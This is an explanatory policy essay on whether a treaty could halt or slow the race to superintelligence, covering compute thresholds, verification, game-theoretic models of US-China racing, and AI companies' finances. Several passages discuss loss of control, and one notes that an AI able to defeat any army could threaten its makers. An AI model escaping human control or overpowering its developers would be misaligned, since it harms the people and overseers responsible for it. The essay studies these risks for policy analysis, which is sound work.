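# Could an International Treaty Halt or Slow the Race to Superhuman Machine Intelligence?

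## What a treaty would have to stop

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though many AI laboratories say they intend to. Some researchers and politicians want states to agree to halt, or at least slow, this work before a laboratory succeeds. Such a treaty would have to specify which work it forbids, which is harder than saying what it aims to prevent.

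### Superintelligence and human-level AI

Researchers usually distinguish ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Under its definition, an ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Superhuman skill in one field is not enough, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is not an ASI.

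The gap between AGI and ASI matters because machines might cross it quickly. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping development before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. This model agreement (the MIRI draft) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt.

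Lawyers would need a more precise definition than "substantially better than humans". *Article II* of a treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for this directly, because an AI that passed would have destroyed humanity. Apparently for this reason, the same article presumes that any unauthorised development exceeding the treaty's other limits is dangerous. A workable treaty has to restrict what goes into an ASI, because by the time anyone recognises one, it is too late to ban it.

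### What goes into an AI model

AI progress depends on computation, algorithms and data. A modern model consists largely of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. Training is the automated process that uses data to adjust the weights until the model performs well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

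Training and inference can use the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, divides a laboratory's computing among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A laboratory can switch chips between these uses from one day to the next. A treaty that aimed to stop capability research but let laboratories keep serving customers would have to distinguish these uses inside a single building.

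A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP measures the computing that goes into training a model, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A treaty can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which it requires monitoring or bans training. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, so inspectors can compare sites that hold different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

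A treaty that limited only chips would not be enough, because better algorithms can reach the same capability with less computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Algorithmic progress adds a further factor of about three, so effective computing grows roughly tenfold a year. If a treaty froze the world's stock of chips but left research alone, threefold annual progress would let the same chips do after three years what had once taken 27 times as many. Some estimates of algorithmic progress run to sixfold a year, which would make the multiple 216. The true figure would probably be lower, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but AI could still advance under such a treaty.

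Data would be even harder for a treaty to control. Good training data may run short, but Genewein and colleagues think developers may get round the shortage by training models on data that the models generate themselves.

As examples of AI progress by late 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They still do not consider current models general enough to be AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes current models as uneven, strong in mathematics, language and general knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories.

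Computing supplies the machines, and neuroscience may supply the design, because the brain is the only working example of general intelligence available to study. The brain's computing power also bears on how much hardware is needed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop whose participants broadly agreed that minds could exist outside biology but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. Most thought machines would match it in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

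Today's developers train networks on data and have not needed a map of the brain. If that method stalls, brain mapping might offer another way forward, up to whole brain emulation. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed map of its structure. Medical funders have their own reasons to pay for such maps, and a treaty that monitored only AI companies would miss this work.

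### The first arguments over a ban

Vinge was also among the first to argue that no prohibition could work. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

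This is a good argument against a ban in one country. It works against a treaty that binds every serious competitor only if somebody will cheat and get away with it, and Vinge did not argue for that. He also raised a difficulty for a treaty that has had less attention. He thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence through computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building superhuman intelligence from nothing. If he was right, a ban on AI would block only some of the routes.

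Seven years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the research. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent robots. He could see no defence less dangerous than the technologies themselves, so he argued that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The United States had reasoned that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so it would be safer if it never developed them.

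Joy acknowledged that compliance gets harder to check as the forbidden activity comes to resemble the legitimate one. Nuclear technology divided fairly well into military and commercial uses, and bomb tests left radioactivity that other states could measure. His three technologies do not divide in that way. Research on them is usually called dual-use because it serves both an accepted purpose, such as medicine or commerce, and the purpose a treaty forbids. Joy still thought verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and an oath for scientists and engineers, who would also have to be ready to expose colleagues. Yet he had argued earlier in the same essay that these technologies need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. That made them frightening, and it would also leave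 inspectors very little to examine.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but disputed Joy's remedy. He asked who would tell millions of cancer patients that work on their treatments was over. He argued that giving up technological progress in a competitive economy would be suicide for companies and nations, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

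Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists not build objects able to copy themselves in a natural environment. This is the most useful idea in the exchange for a treaty, because it shifts the question from whether to ban a technology to which parts of it to ban. But Kurzweil did not say which parts of machine intelligence to ban. Self-copying is a specific ability that engineers can leave out of a design, but general intelligence may arrive through many small improvements to products that people already want, and it is not obvious which of them to leave out.

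In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) called a verifiable treaty a nonstarter. If the United States gave up AI alone, he argued, rogue states would have more incentive to develop it. He doubted a global agreement would work, because the world had already failed to make Iran and North Korea give up their nuclear ambitions, and AI would be harder to control. A bomb requires a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas AI can be developed in many ways, some of them undiscovered, and "can be done in a garage." He also rejected Joy's oath. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecast, governments to stop their own scientists from honouring it, and private industry to pay scientists well to break it. Even those who wanted to comply could not know in advance which discoveries would matter. McGinnis proposed instead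 that the government fund research into AI that would not harm people.

He limited the claim to current technology and geopolitics, and the technology has since changed. Frontier work now takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which is why Scher and colleagues consider verification practical. But development in a garage may become feasible again. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. McGinnis's point about unpredictable discoveries still holds, because anyone who drafts a list of forbidden research has to guess which ideas lead to ASI.

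### Halting, slowing down and exchanging information

Proposals for AI agreements differ greatly in what they would stop. A halt is an agreed stop to work that advances general AI capability, lasting until stated conditions are met. Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades, until developers can continue without risking catastrophe. A slow-down lets development continue at a limited pace or under licence. Some plans combine the two. Gan examines one such scenario, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

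A slow-down is probably easier to win support for than a halt, but it affects risk differently. In Gan's model, the danger comes partly from training new AI models with unknown properties and partly from keeping capable models in use. A halt removes the danger from new training at once, and continued safety research gradually reduces the rest. Under a slow-down, developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spend more months there, so delay may or may not reduce the total risk. A slow-down also looks harder to police, because some research remains legal and inspectors must judge how much is going on.

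Exchanging information does not stop AI development, because states can tell each other about accidents or intentions and keep building. The United States and China have reached this stage, with a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

### Conditions for a feasible treaty

To limit anything, a treaty must meet several conditions at once. One is that more than two states must want it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor did. They admit that the political will for their own proposal does not yet exist.

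The parties must also define what they are giving up. A broad ban is easier to verify, because almost any large AI project would violate it, but fewer states will want it because they would lose more medical and commercial benefits. A narrow ban preserves more of those benefits, but inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted research that looks much the same.

The parties must also be able to check compliance at a cost they will accept. By Gan's test, cooperation can last only if each country's gain from the agreement is at least the cost of enough monitoring to make secret progress unattractive. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspectors may also learn military and commercial secrets, so the gains would have to be larger than his test requires.

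Finally, somebody has to respond to a breach in time. This may be the most demanding condition, but the early writers say little about it. Nuclear non-proliferation has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not think a ban on ASI could survive a single breakout, in which one party abandons the limits, openly or secretly, and builds ASI before the others can react.

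The pressure to break out may not fade even while everyone complies. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips during a pause, if only to serve their customers. In his illustrative example, a rival that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that has stopped. After a two-year pause in which neither side cheated, it would need less than six months, which would leave less time to respond.

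## Whether rival states would gain by stopping

A government will probably keep a treaty only while it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. That expectation depends partly on its rival, which is making the same calculation. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, offers two common descriptions of the contest between the United States and China, and a treaty has much better prospects under one than the other.

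### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to build ASI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. People who think a treaty is hopeless usually have payoffs like these in mind. The numbers are only illustrative. Higher is better, and State 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
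| State 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather hold back together (a payoff of 3 each) than race together (1 each). But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Game theorists call racing the dominant strategy. Both states racing is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

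Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma instead. These are their numbers, again with State 1's payoff first:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a state that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The situation is therefore stable if both states hold back or if both race, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

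In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to change the payoffs. For as long as the treaty lasts, each state must expect that if it cheated, it would be caught and would lose more than it gained. In a trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat on a partner who is complying, so the treaty only has to convince each side that the other is complying.

Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because under their payoffs a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same. The required confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race.

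A state also needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back if being left behind is worse. Katzke and Futerman's table scores holding back alone at 0, just one point below a mutual race. If the score were −20, a state would have to be about 72% sure of its rival. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the two payoffs should be close because a race might end in war or extinction, which is as bad as defeat. Much of the disagreement about a treaty is over how much worse it is to be left behind than for both states to race.

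### Why a race may be worth less than it seems

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how racing affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

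The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from zero, where they do not mind who wins, to one, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

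In many cases, the risk rises when states can see each other's capabilities. For two bitter enemies it goes from 50% to 67%, and for the two half-hearted enemies from zero to 42%. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for a treaty, because inspectors who check compliance may also learn how far each side has got. Armstrong and colleagues point out, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Inspectors should perhaps report whether a state is complying and as little as possible about its progress.

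Nobody in this model can decline to build, so it can show how dangerous a race is but not whether states would agree to avoid one. Katzke and Futerman address that question by accepting the premises of those who want America to race. These premises are that the first state with ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that they care most about their own survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects ASI to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else.

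Katzke and Futerman reply that, if that is right, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop controls. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

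They give an example in which this is still not enough. Suppose the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. If the United States cares only about survival, it will build ASI. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if some chance remained.

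The argument is most persuasive to someone who accepts both premises. A government that doubts ASI would be decisive has less reason to race but also less reason to accept inspectors.

Another objection is that arms control treaties have historically been rare, even though Katzke and Futerman accept that many arms races are trust dilemmas. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to endanger the state being monitored. Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to be an easier case, because an ASI project would need huge data centres that look different from those used for most civilian AI. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing. The second possibility is a serious qualification, because algorithms already improve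 about threefold a year.

### Which game are states playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, derive a simple test in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries choose between baseline development and a faster, riskier kind, and exactly one of them eventually builds AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being the one to build it. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

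A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and in a trust dilemma if it is less than c. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, and cooperation can last only if c is more than 2. Countries that cooperate still develop at the baseline pace, so the test applies more directly to a slow-down than to a halt.

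States may face this choice more than once. Rivals who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheats, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues note that this result does not carry over directly, because the game ends when somebody builds AGI. They therefore add a probability p that AGI fails to arrive in any given round, and consider the threat that if one country ever accelerates, both will from then on.

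If the countries earn the same profits in the meantime whatever they do, the condition for cooperation becomes c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the danger needed for cooperation in the example drops from 2 to 0.2, because a country that cheats gains only one round of advantage before its rival notices and speeds up too. If the rival took six rounds to notice, the figure would be about 0.9, so quick detection is very important. The temptation to cheat also grows as AGI gets closer, so a treaty would be easier to keep if states signed it early.

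In practice, faster development probably earns more profit in the meantime, since it means better products to sell. That makes cooperation harder and is one reason competition among companies matters to a treaty between governments.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a state would have to fear ASI before it preferred a pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to look carefully at the paper's inputs, though it does not affect the algebra.

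In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C if control of ASI is lost. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Racing has a safety level s of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while a state that pauses is perfectly safe. P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. How much racing helps depends on technological uncertainty, σ, through the quantity B = (1 − s)/σ.

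A state will keep a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

The first bracket compares the prize with the risk of racing, and the other two factors measure how much a sprint would improve the state's chances. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, the formula gives 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Each state will therefore keep the pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

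It takes much more to make a state pause while its rival races:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

With the same inputs this is about 8.9. A state that paused alone would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and would still suffer if its rival lost control.

Below 1.6, equal rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where pausing together and racing together are both stable. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

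| Situation | Keeps a mutual pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader (P = 0.8), W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Laggard (P = 0.2), W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Both kinds of pause become easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty, σ, as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins, so σ represents how much luck affects who wins. The more luck there is, the less a state gains by sprinting.

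The laggard is the main obstacle. Its chance of winning rises from 20% to 53% if it races while the leader pauses, whereas the leader's chance rises only from 80% to 95% if it races while the laggard pauses. If both put C at 2, the leader would keep a mutual pause, but the laggard would break it, and the leader would then race too. Roussel and colleagues also identify cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races past it, but with these inputs that happens only when C is between 2.9 and 3.1.

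A treaty could offer the laggard a share of the eventual winner's gains. With W at 0.5, the laggard's threshold for keeping a mutual pause falls from 3.1 to 1.1. The laggard would have to believe the promise, though, and a state with ASI might be able to ignore it.

Inequality does have one advantage, which is that a mutual race stops being stable at a lower value of C. Once C exceeds 3.1, this leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then do best to pause too. Between equal rivals, a mutual race remains stable until C reaches 8.9. Equal rivals need less fear to pause, but over a wide range of C they also need to trust each other.

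### Testing the thresholds

When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds ASI, safely, and collects the prize. The 1.6 threshold therefore applies to a delay and not to a permanent ban, which would give up the prize as well.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion site LessWrong, considers two rivals who each choose whether to build superhuman AI. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get a payoff of zero. If one side builds alone, it either wins or causes doom for everyone. A mutual stop is stable, meaning neither side would gain by building alone, once the probability of doom exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of doom. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

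At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, doom would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. This figure is not directly comparable with 1.6, because the post measures outcomes from the present situation and treats losing as being as far below it as winning is above it. On the other scale, it is a C of about 2.3. States would therefore have to fear doom somewhat more to gain from a permanent ban than to gain from a delay. For a halt that might last decades, the required level of fear is probably in between, since politicians are unlikely to attach much value to a safe ASI in 2060.

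The 15% is debatable. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but acknowledge that median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. At 5%, equal rivals would keep a mutual pause only if C were at least 2.9. The threshold for pausing alone would fall to 5.2, because in this model a less reckless race is also slower.

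States may also disagree about C, but the model gives them the same value. Suppose America puts it at 5 and China at 1, and the two are otherwise equal. America would keep a mutual pause, but China would race regardless and America would then race too, so the less worried state would decide the outcome. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the danger alike, and list this as a limitation.

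Leaders may not see C as philosophers do. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that for an individual politician, getting ASI quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, but the commenter expected them to start at about the time they took extinction seriously. If so, leaders who came to fear ASI would also see more to gain from it.

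Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They also cite the national AI safety institutes founded since. This is weak evidence for a high C, because signing a declaration or founding an institute requires very little sacrifice from a government, while a halt would require a great deal.

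The model also leaves out cheating, so each state either races or pauses openly. But its payoffs can be used to calculate how sure a state would have to be that its rival was really pausing before it paused too. For equal rivals with W at 1, it would have to be 79% sure if C were 2, 48% sure if C were 3, and 20% sure if C were 5. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification can suffice therefore holds in this model too, provided that C is well above the threshold of 1.6. Near that threshold, a state would have to be almost certain.

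These percentages describe a state's confidence in its rival, which is different from the chance that an inspector would catch a cheat. A government might trust its rival partly because it thinks the rival is frightened too. Katzke and Futerman rely on this when they suggest that two states might need little verification if each recognised the other as rational. But it would be hard to tell whether a government was frightened or only pretending to be.

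The model also has only two players and one move. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder with more players, just as the risk generally rises with more players in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. They add that governments are not single actors. The United States elects a president every four years, and a halt that made sense for the country over decades might not make sense for whoever was running that year.

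### The case that racing stays dominant

Some people think the danger will never be large enough to change states' incentives to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a victim can strike back, whereas a state that loses the race to ASI cannot build its own afterwards. He also considers a treaty almost impossible to enforce.

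The post answers that the cost of losing does not affect the decision to break a working agreement. A state whose rival has stopped chooses between the present situation and a gamble that ends in victory or doom, and it does not lose to anyone by not racing. This is correct if the state is sure that its rival is complying. If it is unsure, the cost of losing matters a great deal, because it determines how much assurance the state needs. Ash's argument therefore shows why a trust dilemma could be hard to escape, but it does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

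Other models do begin with a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a single round and concludes that each will sabotage the other, although cooperation would give both the highest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time. This fits the test of Abraham and colleagues, which is whether the shared danger exceeds the private gain.

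Gan likewise assumes that without monitoring each government would race whatever the other did, even though both prefer mutual restraint. In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts it or the race continues. Enough monitoring can make restraint worthwhile. A treaty is therefore possible even if racing is the dominant strategy today, but it would need much better inspection than in a trust dilemma. Gan adds that deterrence would take more monitoring if cheating were found out late, because governments discount distant losses and a catastrophe might come first.

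Whoever decides to race may also not suffer all the resulting harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that it becomes rational for companies to deploy AI systems that nobody has properly checked, because they keep the gains while society shares the risks. A government that listened mainly to such companies would act as if C were lower than it is for the country.

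The case for racing also depends on what China is doing. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, and cited a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to spend over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. But a company's plans do not establish what the Chinese government wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

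If this is right, an American sprint would be a serious mistake, because in a trust dilemma a state should race if it sees its rival racing, so China would then have reason to race too. China might also see less to gain from being first, which would make a pause easier to agree on. But intentions can change quickly, and a treaty would have to hold even if the Chinese government changed its mind.

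### What pausing alone would cost

The United States could also stop first and hope that China followed. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would then lose its lead in about six months. A year's pause would leave it roughly six months behind if China carried on at the same speed. The estimate is a judgement about companies whose best work may be secret, so the true figure could easily be several months more or less. In Gan's example, a rival working in secret needs a year to close a six-month gap, but China could close it sooner because it would have no need for secrecy if only the United States had stopped.

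Six months might be useful for safety research at a critical moment, but it is very short compared with a halt that might last decades, and pausing for that long would leave the leader level with its rivals or behind them. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing alone would cut a state's chance of winning from 80% to 47%. The state would accept that only if it estimated C at 2.9 or more.

The leader would give up much less by making a conditional offer. It could announce that it will stop if its rival does, and keep its lead until the rival agrees. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a promise, if credible, would be enough to get the rival to join. They also concede that a public statement is a weak commitment, and that no realistic promise between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. The rival would therefore want to inspect the data centres itself.

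## Commercial and humanitarian incentives to continue

Governments would sign a treaty, but it would mostly be companies that had to stop. These companies have raised and promised enormous sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and they have influence over governments. There is also a humanitarian reason to continue, because if superintelligence could cure diseases and make people richer, some people would die during a delay whom it could have saved.

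### Revenue, spending and share offerings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are unusually easy to examine. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. American rules require audits of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of figures for more recent months, so its 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

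OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $40 billion in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited, and the second is uncertain.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its own capital spending is small, at $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But by 30 September it had contractually committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That equals about 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter.

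Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts contracts worth up to $807 billion in the October prospectus, including a lease from SpaceX that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Tully counted $630 billion and found that Anthropic must pay about 70% of that ($441 billion) even if it doesn't use the computers.

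Data centre owners are spending far more on equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These figures are unaudited forecasts.

Investors are supplying some of the money. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in June. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Google announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

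### How money would resist a halt

Money that a company has already spent should not affect its decision whether to stop, because stopping won't recover it, although executives may find that hard to accept. Money it has promised to spend can matter. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and many can leave at any time, but much of its computing bill is fixed. Anthropic has warned that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and make a default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

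A halt that still allowed inference would hurt Anthropic less, because it could use its rented chips to serve customers. But it booked those chips for a much larger business than it has today, and it expects better models to attract the additional customers.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers abandon old models because somebody offers a newer one. If every company stopped, there would be nothing newer to buy, so the figure does not imply that a six-month halt would destroy 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A company that paused alone would lose much more than one that paused with its rivals.

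Even a universal halt would hurt the leading companies. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that openly downloadable models are only about four months behind the best private ones, and one Chinese model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If a treaty capped capability, the followers would soon reach the cap and compete on price. The leaders would lose the premium they charge for being ahead, while the followers might do well. Companies would therefore disagree about where to set the cap.

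Investors have also paid for future growth. Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and its shares ended the first day worth around $2 trillion. Those valuations are 22 to 29 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Some of the expected growth could come from more people using existing models, but a long halt would eliminate the rest.

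Shareholders cannot easily vote Anthropic's leaders out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company must balance profit against the public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. Investors can still refuse to provide the next round of funding, which matters a great deal to a company that has promised to spend so much.

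Losses from a halt would spread well beyond the AI companies. AI stocks account for nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI disappoints, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will not arrive. A halt could have the same effects, and voters would blame the government that agreed to it.

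With this much at stake, companies spend heavily on politics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry does not lobby as a bloc, however. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

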